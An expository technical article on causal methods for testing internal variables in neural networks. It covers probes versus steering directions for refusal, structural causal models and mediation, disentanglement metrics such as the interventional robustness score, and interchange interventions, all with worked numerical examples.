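# Testing by intervention whether an internal variable controls a model's safety-relevant behaviour

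## Interventions, confounders and mediators

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carry out most requests and refuse some. They compute their responses by arithmetic on internal numbers, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find which of those numbers are responsible for a particular behaviour. They test a candidate by intervention, which means changing an internal quantity from outside, letting the rest of the computation run as usual, and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. Developers would like to use such quantities to detect dangerous requests and to make a model refuse them.

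A typical study begins with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations alone whether the model will refuse a prompt. Researchers fit the probe on a few hundred prompts that the model refuses and a few hundred that it answers. If the probe then classifies 95 of 100 new prompts correctly, it has found something in the network that correlates with refusal. However high the probe's accuracy, it does not show whether that something *controls* refusal.

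### Directions, and what one can do to them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers, 32 or 48 of them in models of moderate size. At every layer and token position, the network computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. In a transformer, the usual architecture, each layer adds its output to what earlier layers computed, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines its value at a token as the token's input embedding (the numbers the network starts from for that token) plus the output of every block up to and including the layer in question.

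The activations *h*, a list of several thousand numbers, are a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is an arrow *w* of length one in that space. Multiplying *h* by *w* entry by entry and adding up the products gives a single number, *w·h*, which measures how far the point lies along the arrow. A linear probe is a direction plus a threshold on that number. Researchers hope that one direction carries one concept, but a single neuron, or a subspace spanned by several directions, could carry it instead. The term "internal variable" covers all three.

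There are three common ways to intervene on a direction while the model runs. Ablation subtracts the part of *h* along the direction, leaving *h* − (*w·h*)*w*, so the reading is zero on every prompt. Steering adds a fixed vector to give *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. Replacement, also called interchange intervention or activation patching, overwrites the reading on one prompt with the reading from another.

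The best direction for reading a concept is not necessarily a good one for changing it. For example, suppose refused prompts average one unit higher than answered prompts on one activation and the same on a second. Within each group, both activations have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The linear probe that best separates the groups is the Fisher discriminant, which is the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix times the difference in means. Up to scale, it weights the activations 1 and −0.8. The negative weight improves the probe because subtracting part of the second activation cancels some of the noise it shares with the first. Steering along (1, −0.8) is odd, though, because it also lowers the second activation, which has the same average in both groups. Steering along the difference in means, (1, 0), changes only the first activation.

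In real models, too, the direction that best detects a concept is often not the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous family of directions running from a noise-adjusted probe to the mean difference, and compared their steering effects at a fixed amount of disturbance to unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe was not the best steering direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and directions nearer the mean difference tended to steer better. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions along which a change has a large downstream effect. This raised median steering performance by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. For refusal, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) reports a direction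 that detects harm well but does not control refusal when amplified. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a refitted probe with the same accuracy as the original but half the causal effect.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

The vocabulary for distinguishing these things comes from causal inference. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by a function of its direct causes and independent noise. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write each function as *v* ← *f*(*pa*, *u*), where *pa* is the values of the direct causes and *u* is background factors outside the model. The arrow marks a one-way assignment, unlike an equation, which one could solve for either side.

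The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level depends on the knob, the flame on the gas level and the igniter, and the state of the meat on the flame. With the knob on high and the igniter pressed, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If some outside means sets the flame to low, the meat comes out rare, but the knob stays on high. Intervening on a variable, written do(*X* = *x*), replaces the function that determines *X* with the constant *x* and leaves every other function unchanged. This cuts the variable's link to its usual causes, so the change can affect only variables downstream of it.

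Observing a variable's value is different from setting it. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose notation this section uses, illustrates this with a garden sprinkler in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*. Someone who sees the sprinkler on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain, but someone who has just turned it on can infer neither from its being on.

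Three variables are enough to put numbers on the difference. In the encyclopedia's example a woman named Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas have no effect on migraines. The deficiency is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together although neither causes the other. The arithmetic runs as follows:

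- She eats a banana on 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of days.
- She has both banana and migraine on 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 17% of days.
- So P(migraine | banana) = 0.17 / 0.26 ≈ 0.65, against about 0.12 on days without a banana.
- But P(migraine | do(banana)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and it is 0.26 under do(no banana) as well.

Forcing the banana on her leaves the share of deficient days at 20%, which is why the association vanishes.

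In a model, refusal could take the place of the migraine, a high reading on the probe's direction the place of the banana, and some other concept encoded by earlier layers the place of the deficiency. That concept would affect both the reading and refusal. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility for a probe that predicts refusal accurately in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability. With Cheryl's numbers, the model would refuse 65% of the prompts with a high reading and 12% of the rest, and forcing the reading high would not change the refusal rate.

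Confounding can give a correlation the opposite sign from the causal effect. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everyone else. With one choice of the example's free parameter, nobody on the first treatment recovers, while 37.5% of patients on the second do. If physicians assigned the treatments regardless of age, 40% would recover on the first and 30% on the second. Similarly, a direction could correlate positively with refusal even though pushing activations along it makes refusal rarer.

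Medicine needs randomised trials to estimate do-quantities. They are much easier to obtain in a language model, which is literally a structural causal model, because the activations at each layer are a known function of those at the layer before. Anyone who has the weights can set any activation to any value and run the rest of the network. However, the weights are not labelled to show which activations represent "this request is harmful". The variables of interest are therefore hypotheses about the network, and this causes most of the difficulty in the methods that follow.

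### Mediators and identifiability

Most claims about refusal directions are claims about mediation. A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. Here the cause is the harmfulness of the request, the outcome is refusal, and the proposed mediator is the value of the model's activations along some direction. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) frames the usual question as how much of an effect goes through the mediator and how much goes through other paths. Interpretability researchers have adopted this framework so widely that *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) uses it to survey their whole field.

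Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) defines the indirect effect as the change in the outcome when the cause stays at its baseline but the mediator is set to the value it would have had if the cause had changed. This definition translates almost directly into an experiment on a network. To test refusal, an experimenter can run the model on a harmless request, overwrite the internal variable with its value on a harmful request, and count refusals.

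In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 2% of harmless requests and 98% of harmful ones, so the total effect of harmfulness is 96 percentage points. Giving the mediator its harmful value while keeping the request harmless raises refusals to 60%, so the mediator alone produces 58 points of that effect. The reverse experiment keeps the request harmful and gives the mediator its harmless value, and refusals fall to 10%, a drop of 88 points. The two results are compatible, and reporting only one would give an incomplete account of the mediator's role. Together they would mean that refusal nearly always needs a high mediator value, but that a high value is often not enough without something else that harmful requests supply.

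A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence and assumptions determine it uniquely, or up to a stated harmless ambiguity, such as the length of a vector that represents a direction. Observation alone is often not enough. For example, three variables *X*, *Y* and *Z* may all be correlated, with *X* and *Z* becoming independent once *Y* is known. As the encyclopedia shows, three causal structures fit this pattern: *X* → *Y* → *Z*, the same chain reversed, and *Y* as the common cause of *X* and *Z*. More observational data cannot distinguish them, but setting *Y* from outside can, because only *Z* responds in the first structure, only *X* in the second, and both in the third.

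Computation runs forward through a network's layers, so the causal order is rarely in doubt. But two different directions in activation space, or two different sets of components, can produce the same result under every intervention that anyone has tried. Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for a set of hypotheses that cannot be distinguished on the available evidence. This problem is unresolved for refusal. According to the literature review in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), one group found a single direction that mediates refusal and another found several independent ones.

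### Three levels of evidence about refusal

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues call these seeing, doing and imagining. Evidence from one level generally does not settle questions at the next. Joshi and colleagues work through refusal at each level, and their example is a good guide to which claims a given experiment supports.

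At the level of association, a researcher labels prompts by whether the model refuses and tests whether the activations help to predict the label (whether P(*y* | *h*) differs from P(*y*)). If they do, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not yet that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. In support, Joshi and colleagues cite an older study of BERT, an early language model from Google. Elazar and colleagues removed the information that probes exploit from BERT's activations and measured how much its word predictions suffered. How accurately a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on it, so high probe accuracy is a poor guide to what a network uses.

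At the level of intervention, the researcher sets the activations to some value and compares P(*y* | do(*h* = *h̃*)) with the ordinary rate of refusal. A difference supports the claim that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. This removes the confounding in Cheryl's case, because a common cause further up can no longer change the reading. The difference does not support the stronger claim that this is *the* mechanism of refusal, since other routes through the network may do the same job. Nor does it support the claim that the effect will hold on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Joshi and colleagues are similarly strict about steering. They call a vector that reliably pushes a model towards refusal a "control handle", which may mix several concepts or work by a route that the model does not normally use.

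A counterfactual question concerns one particular case. Bareinboim and colleagues contrast the interventional question "will braking hard avoid an accident?" with the counterfactual question "was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?". If a jailbreak has succeeded on a specific prompt, a researcher can ask what change in the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer applies to that run and may not hold for other prompts. Pearl's method for answering counterfactual questions has three steps: infer the background factors from what happened, change the variable, and recompute the outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the second step, and that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are interventional.

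That objection seems too severe for statements about raw activations. The background factors of a run are the prompt and the random numbers that pick each token, and a researcher can keep both fixed and run the model again, which nobody can do with a patient or a car. The researcher can therefore check exactly whether the output would have been a refusal had the activations at layer 14 taken particular values. The objection does apply to statements about concepts. Whether the model would have refused *had it treated the request as harmful* depends on which activations count as treating a request as harmful, and rerunning the model does not settle that.

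Researchers often make claims at a higher level of the ladder than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues compared the level of the method with the level of the wording for 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In roughly half, the wording could be read as claiming more than the method supports. This figure is rough because language models did the rating, under human oversight, and the ratings depend on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates".

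### Two research traditions

Two groups of researchers test internal variables by intervening at different points. Those who study disentangled representations, in which each part should respond to only one property of the world, assume that the data are shaped by generative factors such as an object's colour or position. They change one factor, hold the others fixed and observe the representation. The interventional robustness score, for instance, measures how little a feature changes when every factor except its own changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually don't assume that such factors exist, and they change the representation itself and observe the model's output.

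The first kind of experiment tests the link from the world to the internal variable, and the second tests the link from the internal variable to behaviour. A direction could track harmfulness perfectly and have no influence on refusal. It could also trigger refusal when someone intervenes on it, yet respond mainly to rude wording in ordinary use. Claiming that a model refuses harmful requests *because* this variable tracks harm therefore requires evidence for both links. The first link is harder to test in language than in images, where the method developed. A graphics program can turn a red cube blue without changing its size or position, but nobody can make a request harmful without changing its words, and this changes other properties of the request too.

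## Tests of disentanglement on images with known factors

Researchers who study disentangled representations mostly use images that a graphics program draws from known values of generative factors, such as shape, size and position.

The features under test usually come from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses each image into a handful of numbers, the features, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. The basic training objective doesn't tie each feature to one factor, because a decoder can undo any reversible scrambling of the features. Without labels or further assumptions, no training method is guaranteed to recover the true factors, so researchers measure how well a trained model's features match them.

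### Disentangled causal processes

The measurement rests on an assumption about how the images come about. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, call a causal process disentangled if its factors may share causes but do not cause one another. As a structural causal model, it looks like this:

- Each confounder *C* gets its value from noise alone.
- Each factor is *Gᵢ* ← *fᵢ*(*PAᵢ*, *Nᵢ*), where *PAᵢ* is the set of confounders that affect it and *Nᵢ* is its own independent noise.
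- The image is *X* ← *g*(*G*₁, …, *Gₖ*, *N*), a function of all the factors and some further noise.

In a disentangled process, no factor is an input to another. Suter and colleagues give the example of a robot that handles 3D-printed objects. If the printer can make certain shapes only in certain colours, shape and colour will be correlated in the objects the robot sees. But the process still counts as disentangled, because repainting an object does not change its shape.

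Under this assumption, a researcher can work out what an intervention would do from images that already exist. Suppose the question is how colour affects some feature. The feature might average higher on red objects only because the printer makes most cubes in red. This association runs from colour back to the printer and then forward through shape to the image. Causal inference calls such a route a back-door path, because it enters colour through an arrow that points into it. Every back-door path from colour to the image passes through some other factor, so comparing red and blue objects that agree in all other factors blocks them all. The researcher doesn't need to know anything about the printer. Averaging these comparisons gives

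*p*(*x* | do(*Gⱼ* = *g*)) = Σ *p*(*x* | *g*, *r*) *p*(*r*),

where the sum runs over *r*, the combinations of values that the other factors can take. Ordinary conditioning would weight the same terms by *p*(*r* | *g*), how common each combination is among red objects in particular. Without confounding the two weights are equal, and conditioning is enough.

The adjustment is valid only because no factor causes another. If red paint also made objects larger, comparing objects of equal size would remove part of the effect of colour.

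### The interventional robustness score

Suter and colleagues build the interventional robustness score (IRS) out of such interventions, holding a feature's own factor fixed while the others change.

As an illustration, take prompts instead of images, with two binary factors: harm (1 for a harmful request) and tone (1 for formal wording). Each equals 1 for half of the prompts, and they are independent. The feature is *Z* = harm + 0.5 tone, so it mainly registers harm but also responds to tone. With harm as the target factor, the score takes four steps:

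1. The post-interventional disagreement is the distance between two averages of *Z*. One is the average after setting the target factor alone, and the other is the average after setting the other factors as well. With harm set to 1, *Z* averages 1.25. Setting tone to 0 as well gives 1.0, and setting it to 1 gives 1.5, so the disagreement is 0.25 in both cases.
2. The maximum is taken over all settings of the other factors. Here it is 0.25.
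3. The expectation averages this maximum over the values of the target factor, weighted by how often each occurs. With harm set to 0 the maximum is again 0.25, so the expectation is 0.25.
4. The normalisation divides by the same quantity computed with no factor held fixed. *Z* averages 0.75 overall, and its extreme values, 0 and 1.5, both lie 0.75 away from that. The IRS is one minus the ratio: 1 − 0.25/0.75 ≈ 0.67.

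In symbols, with *I* for the target factor, *J* for the factors that change and *d* for a distance, the disagreement is

*d*( E[*Z* | do(*G_I* = *g_I*)], E[*Z* | do(*G_I* = *g_I*, *G_J* = *g_J*)] ).

With tone as the target, changing harm moves *Z* by 0.5 from its average, so the IRS is 1 − 0.5/0.75 ≈ 0.33. Suter and colleagues take a feature's highest IRS over all factors as its disentanglement score. *Z* therefore counts as a harm feature with a score of 0.67, compared with 1 for a feature that depended on harm alone.

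The definition also works for groups of features and factors, which helps when a model stores one factor in several numbers, for instance an angle as its sine and cosine.

Confounding changes the raw averages. Suppose that 90% of the harmless prompts are formal but 10% of the harmful ones are, perhaps because the two sets come from different sources. Half of the prompts are still harmful, and *Z* is the same function as before. Harmful prompts now average 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05 and harmless ones 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so harm appears to raise *Z* by 0.6, although intervening on harm would raise it by 1.0. The apparent effect of tone even has the wrong sign. Formal prompts average 0.6 and informal ones 0.9, so formal wording appears to lower *Z* by 0.3, although it actually raises it by 0.5.

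Suter and colleagues correct for this by reweighting. To estimate the average of *Z* under do(harm = 1), they would weight each harmful prompt by the inverse of how common harm is among prompts with the same tone. In a set of 1,000 prompts, 450 are harmful and informal and 50 are harmful and formal. Each of the 50 counts nine times as much as each of the 450, and the weighted average is 1.25, as with independent factors. The IRS is again 0.67 for harm and 0.33 for tone. Unweighted averages would give 0.40 and −0.20, and the second is outside the score's intended range of 0 to 1.

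The correction depends heavily on rare cases, because 50 prompts carry half the weight. If the set contained no harmful formal prompts, there would be nothing to reweight. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of factors, so a dataset that covers them all soon becomes very large.

### Five models on dSprites

Suter and colleagues tested the IRS on dSprites, a standard set of simple images with five factors: shape, scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. The set contains every combination exactly once, so the factors are not confounded and the data need no reweighting. They trained five kinds of VAE, each with ten features, and compared the IRS with two older scores. The first uses a random forest trained to predict each factor from the features, and is high if each feature is important for only one factor. The second is high if each feature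 shares mutual information, a general measure of statistical dependence, with only one factor.

| Model | IRS | Feature importance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Annealed β-VAE | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

The three scores rank the models differently. β-TCVAE comes first on the IRS, ties for first on mutual information and comes last on feature importance. Some of this disagreement has little to do with disentanglement, because β-TCVAE uses only a few of its ten features and the scores weight unused features differently when they average over a model. Its designers had also tuned it without treating shape as a factor.

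Comparing single features avoids the averaging problem. Across all 50 features, the IRS and the mutual-information score are positively correlated, with some exceptions. The clearest is a DIP-VAE feature that ranks in the top 18% on feature importance and the top 33% on mutual information, but in the bottom 4% on the IRS. On average this feature is almost a linear function of scale, so it does well on both older scores as a scale feature. But changing the position or orientation while scale is held fixed still changes its value a lot. These effects are noisy, and some appear only when several factors change together, so a score that compares one feature with one factor at a time picks up little of them.

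The worst-case step in the IRS exposes this weakness, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on a feature in unusual conditions. The older scores may describe typical behaviour more fairly, because a single odd combination of factors can lower the IRS considerably. Suter and colleagues recommend using both types of score. The IRS remains in use. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) ranks models by their average rank on four metrics, including the IRS.

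### High robustness without separation

A model can score high on the IRS without having separated the factors. Reddy, Godfrey L and Balasubramanian (2021), in *On Causally Disentangled Representations*, show this with an extreme case. They made 432 images in which every cylinder is red, every cone green and every cube blue, and trained four kinds of VAE on them. All four scored 0.99 on the IRS, although they could not have learned to tell shape from colour from these images. One model reached 0.99 after only ten passes through the data, when its reconstructions were still poor.

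This result occurs because the estimation procedure compares only combinations of factors that occur in the data. Each shape in these images has only one colour, so fixing the shape leaves nothing to vary, and any feature looks robust. The same would happen with prompts if every harmless one were formal and every harmful one informal. A feature that detected only tone would then get a perfect score for harm.

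Reddy and colleagues propose two further metrics. Unconfoundedness measures whether different factors use different features. They choose a number ρ and, for each factor, take the ρ features that the IRS matches to it best. For each pair of factors, they divide the number of features the two sets share by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. Unconfoundedness is one minus the average of this ratio over all pairs, so it is 1 if no two factors share a feature and 0 if all factors use the same ones. For example, if there are only two factors, one with features 1, 2 and 3 and the other with 2, 3 and 6, they share two features out of four, and the score is 0.5.

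Counterfactual generativeness tests the decoder by intervening on the features instead of the factors, much as interchange interventions do in language models. To test the background of an image, for example, Reddy and colleagues push the features matched to the background far from their current values, decode the result, and use a trained classifier to estimate the probability that the new image still shows the old background. The change in this probability is the effect of the matched features. They then measure the effect of all the remaining features in the same way. The metric is the absolute difference between the two average effects, averaged over factors. It is 1 when the matched features fully control each factor and the others have no influence on it. The formula is flawed because, with the absolute value, the metric would also be 1 if the matched features had no influence on each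 factor and the others fully controlled it.

To test models on confounded data, Reddy and colleagues made CANDLE, a set of 12,546 images of simple objects in front of realistic panoramic backgrounds. The images vary in six factors: the object (cube, sphere, cylinder, cone or torus), its size, its colour, its rotation, the scene and the direction of an artificial light. These factors allow 21,600 combinations, so at least 42% are missing. Reddy and colleagues left many out on purpose because they would look wrong. For example, there are no large objects in the hall and no yellow objects on the bridge, where they would blend into the warm colours. None of the factors causes another, but the scene constrains size, colour and shape throughout the dataset.

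On CANDLE, the same models score high on the IRS and low on unconfoundedness. With five features per factor (ρ = 5), β-VAE scores 0.85 on the IRS and 0.11 on unconfoundedness, β-TCVAE 0.82 and 0.11, and FactorVAE 0.88 and 0.13. Choosing five of each model's 64 features at random for each factor would give an unconfoundedness of about 0.96, so 0.11 means that nearly the same features ranked highest for every factor.

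A likely reason is that these models mostly encode the background. Reddy and colleagues found that the reconstructions tend to reproduce the scene but lose the small object in front of it. A feature that encodes only the scene doesn't change when the object does, so it gets a high IRS for scene. The overall IRS averages each feature's score for its best-matching factor, so a model isn't penalised if no feature encodes shape or size. When Reddy and colleagues trained FactorVAE with some labels and an extra penalty for losing the object, unconfoundedness rose to 0.27 while the IRS fell to 0.61.

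Unconfoundedness relies on the IRS to match features to factors, so errors in the matching carry over into the score. The score also depends on ρ. On dSprites, which has no confounding, the same β-TCVAE model scores 0.90 with one feature per factor and 0.60 with two.

Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, report better results on CANDLE for LANCA, a model that learns causal relations between its features during training. LANCA scores 0.80 on the IRS and 0.52 on unconfoundedness with ρ = 5, clearly better than FactorVAE's 0.27 in the same experiment. But LANCA has only twelve features, and random choices of five out of twelve would score about 0.72 on unconfoundedness. Ong and colleagues also used the true factors to select the settings with the best unconfoundedness for every model, which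 requires labelled data.

### When factors cause one another

Many real factors do not fit the definition of a disentangled process. In images of a pendulum, for example, the pendulum's angle and the light's position determine the shadow's length and position. Ong and colleagues therefore leave the IRS out of their pendulum experiments. They argue that changing a cause must change the feature that represents its effect, so the score would penalise a model for learning the physics correctly.

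The definition by Suter and colleagues also intervenes on the target factor. To test a feature that registers only a shadow, one fixes the shadow's length by intervention and then moves the light. Fixing the length cuts the link between light and shadow, so neither the shadow nor the feature changes, and the correct model scores 1. It would score lower if the test moved the light and let the shadow follow.

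The main difficulty is getting the data, because ordinary images never show a light moving while its shadow stays still. A graphics program could draw such images, but an encoder trained on ordinary ones might respond to them in ways that reveal little about its normal behaviour. Estimating the score from ordinary images does not work either, because the adjustment formula assumes that factors do not cause one another. If the effect always follows its cause, the data also contain fewer combinations to compare, which tends to raise the score, as with the red cylinders. Ong and colleagues are probably right to leave the IRS out, but the greater risk is that it would be too lenient.

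Another option is to require less invariance. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of methods that, after an intervention, require only the variables that are not downstream of it to stay stable. If the light moves, the shadow features may change but the angle feature must not. This requires knowing which factor causes which. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) points out that different causal structures require incompatible invariances, and that enforcing the wrong one discards information the model needs for prediction.

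Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) use no interventions in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*. For each pair of feature and factor, they test statistically whether the feature still depends on the factor once all the other factors are known. A shadow feature should pass, because it should not depend on the position of the light once the shadow is known. Their score, T-MEX, counts the pairs in which the test result differs from what the researcher's hypothesis predicts, so 0 is best. In the prompt example, the hypothesis that *Z* measures only harm predicts that *Z* does not depend on tone once harm is known. With enough data, the test would detect this dependence, so *Z* would score 1.

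T-MEX's main advantage is that it handles causal links between factors. But it counts errors without measuring their size, so with enough data *Z* = harm + 0.05 tone would get the same score as *Z* = harm + 0.5 tone. It also fails when the other factors completely determine a factor. If the angle and the light determine the shadow, the shadow cannot vary once they are known, so the test cannot detect that a shadow feature depends on the shadow.

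In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) describe a simple system with this problem, an electrical circuit with four measurable factors: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A model with one feature for temperature and one for current loses no information, and a model with features for all four is equally correct. No metric they tested reliably detected that a factor was redundant when it depended on two or more others.

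Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, instead propose measures based on information. They note that when factors are dependent, even a perfect feature for one carries information about another. For example, if a feature encodes a banana's shape, one can infer from it that the fruit is probably yellow. They therefore require only that, once the shape is known, the feature gives no further information about colour. Their measure of this, minimality, is the share of a feature's information that concerns its own factor. Sufficiency, their second measure, is the share of the information about a factor that its best feature contains.

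They trained 36 encoders on each of three image datasets and ranked them by minimality and by the IRS. The two rankings agreed strongly at every level of dependence between factors they tested, while most older metrics correlated weakly or negatively with the IRS. Minimality is therefore a promising substitute for the IRS when comparing models, because it can be computed without estimating the effects of interventions.

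The absolute value of minimality is harder to interpret. In the prompt example with independent factors, *Z* takes four equally likely values and so carries 2 bits. Harm accounts for 1 of them, so minimality is 0.50. When 90% of harmless and 10% of harmful prompts are formal, *Z* carries 1.47 bits, and minimality rises to 0.68 although the feature has not changed. In both cases, minimality is the same for tone as for harm, because information does not depend on how far a factor moves the feature.

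Almudévar and Ortega regard this rise as correct, because if harm and tone nearly always go together, a feature that mixes them is still mostly about harm. *Who Guards the Guardians?* argues instead that a score should depend only on the encoder, not on correlations in the data. The second view seems better for deciding what a feature responds to, because under the first, a researcher could improve a feature's score by collecting prompts in which harm and tone go together more often.

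Several common metrics fail this requirement. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with one feature and averages the correlations. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues built features that were mixtures of all the factors, and MCC still reached 0.97 when the factors were highly correlated. They also prove that MCC approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors approaches 1.

Li and colleagues studied causally related factors on CausalVerse, a large synthetic benchmark, keeping the causal constraints fixed and varying the training objective. A probe could recover between 69% and 94% of the variance in the true factors from all the features together, but MCC was only between 0.08 and 0.62. The features therefore contained most of the information about the factors, but mostly not in separate features. Because correlation inflates MCC, the true separation may have been even worse.

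The number of examples also matters. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues filled features with random noise and still measured an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many features as examples. The more features there are, the more likely one is to match a factor by chance. This is a particular problem for language models, because a test on a layer with 4,096 activations and a few hundred labelled prompts has several times more features than examples. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues recommend using far more examples than features and reporting a random encoder's score alongside the real encoder's.

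## How interchange interventions test an internal variable

Interchange interventions test whether an internal variable affects a model's behaviour. While the model processes one prompt, the experimenter replaces the value at one location in the network with the value that location takes on another prompt, then checks whether the output changes exactly as a hypothesis about that location predicts.

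### Replacing an intermediate sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. A person might first work out *a* + *b* and then add *c*. The hypothesis is that the network does the same and stores the intermediate sum at a location *L*, such as a group of neurons in one layer. The test has four steps:

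1. Run the network on the source prompt, (4, 5, 6), and store the activations at *L*.
2. Run it on the base prompt, (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the activations at *L* with the stored ones before the later layers use them.
3. Work out the hypothesis's prediction. The intermediate sum is now 4 + 5 = 9 and *c* is still 3, so the output should be 12.
4. Compare the network's output with 12.

Without the intervention the output would be 6. If it stays at 6, *L* does not hold the sum in a form that the later layers use. If it becomes 15, the later layers get all three numbers from *L*.

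An output of 12 fits the hypothesis but cannot confirm it, because each number in the source is 3 higher than in the base, so replacing any two of them gives 12. The source (2, 4, 7) would distinguish the pairs because its numbers are 1, 2 and 4 higher than those in the base. The output would be 9 if *L* carried *a* and *b*, 11 if it carried *a* and *c*, and 12 if it carried *b* and *c*.

Even an output of 9 would not show that *L* stores the *sum*, because the intervention would have the same effect if *L* held *a* and *b* separately and a later layer added them.

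### Direct and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was one of the first papers to use such replacements on language models. It applied mediation analysis to gender stereotypes in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio *y* of "he" to "she" is 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio is 13.1.

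Let *y*(*word*, *mediator*) be this ratio when the prompt contains the first word and the mediator has the value it takes with the second. The three effects are

total effect = *y*(man, man) / *y*(nurse, nurse) − 1

direct effect = *y*(man, nurse) / *y*(nurse, nurse) − 1

indirect effect = *y*(nurse, man) / *y*(nurse, nurse) − 1,

each averaged over many prompts. For this prompt the total effect is about 93. The indirect effect is an interchange intervention with the nurse prompt as the base and the man prompt as the source. The direct effect reverses the roles: the prompt changes, but the mediator keeps its old value.

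Direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. In the hypothetical refusal example from the first section, the indirect effect is 58 percentage points and the direct effect is 8 (from 2% to 10%), but the total is 96. The remaining 30 points appear only when the request and the mediator change together. Vig and colleagues found that the two effects nearly added up to the total in GPT-2, which surprised them because the network is non-linear.

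They also measured the indirect effects of attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens. The prompts were sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", each with one stereotypical and one anti-stereotypical continuation. Changing the attention patterns of only 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all of them. Ten heads that increase the effect can match the net effect of all 144 because many other heads reduce it.

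Mediation analysis reveals little about what a component represents, because any change in the right direction counts towards the indirect effect. The addition test, by contrast, requires the output to be one particular number.

### When a network implements an algorithm

Causal abstraction turns this stricter requirement into a definition. The researcher writes the hypothesised algorithm as a structural causal model and assigns each of its variables to a location in the network. The network implements the algorithm if corresponding interventions on the two always have matching effects. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) expresses this as the requirement that intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's variables must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

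For the addition network, the condition is

algorithm(base, with *S* ← *S*(source)) = network(base, with *L* ← *L*(source)),

where *S* is the intermediate sum. It must hold for every pair of inputs, and a similar condition must hold for the location of *c*. With whole numbers from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 inputs and therefore a million ordered pairs.

Correct answers on ordinary inputs do not show which algorithm a network uses, because many algorithms give the same answers. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) illustrates this with networks that read two handwritten digits and a pointer. A small pointer selects the left digit, a large one selects the right digit, and the network reports whether the selected digit is large. In one test, the algorithm the designers intended mispredicted the results of 52% of the interventions. Whichever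 algorithm an auditor chose by only observing the networks, it would mispredict at least 36% of these interventions for some network that fitted all the observations.

Since perfect agreement is rare, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network gives the predicted output. What counts as a good IIA depends on the task. If a location in the addition network has no influence, intervening on it never changes the output, so the output matches the prediction only when *a* + *b* is the same in both prompts. This is true of about 7% of pairs, which gives an IIA of about 0.07. In a task with yes-or-no answers, a location with no influence can easily have an IIA of 0.5.

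The 2021 paper tested the definition on natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the dataset, for example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A program had labelled the sentence pairs by comparing matching phrases and combining the results step by step, which gave the researchers an algorithm to look for in the networks they trained. BERT reached 88% accuracy on the task, and an LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46%.

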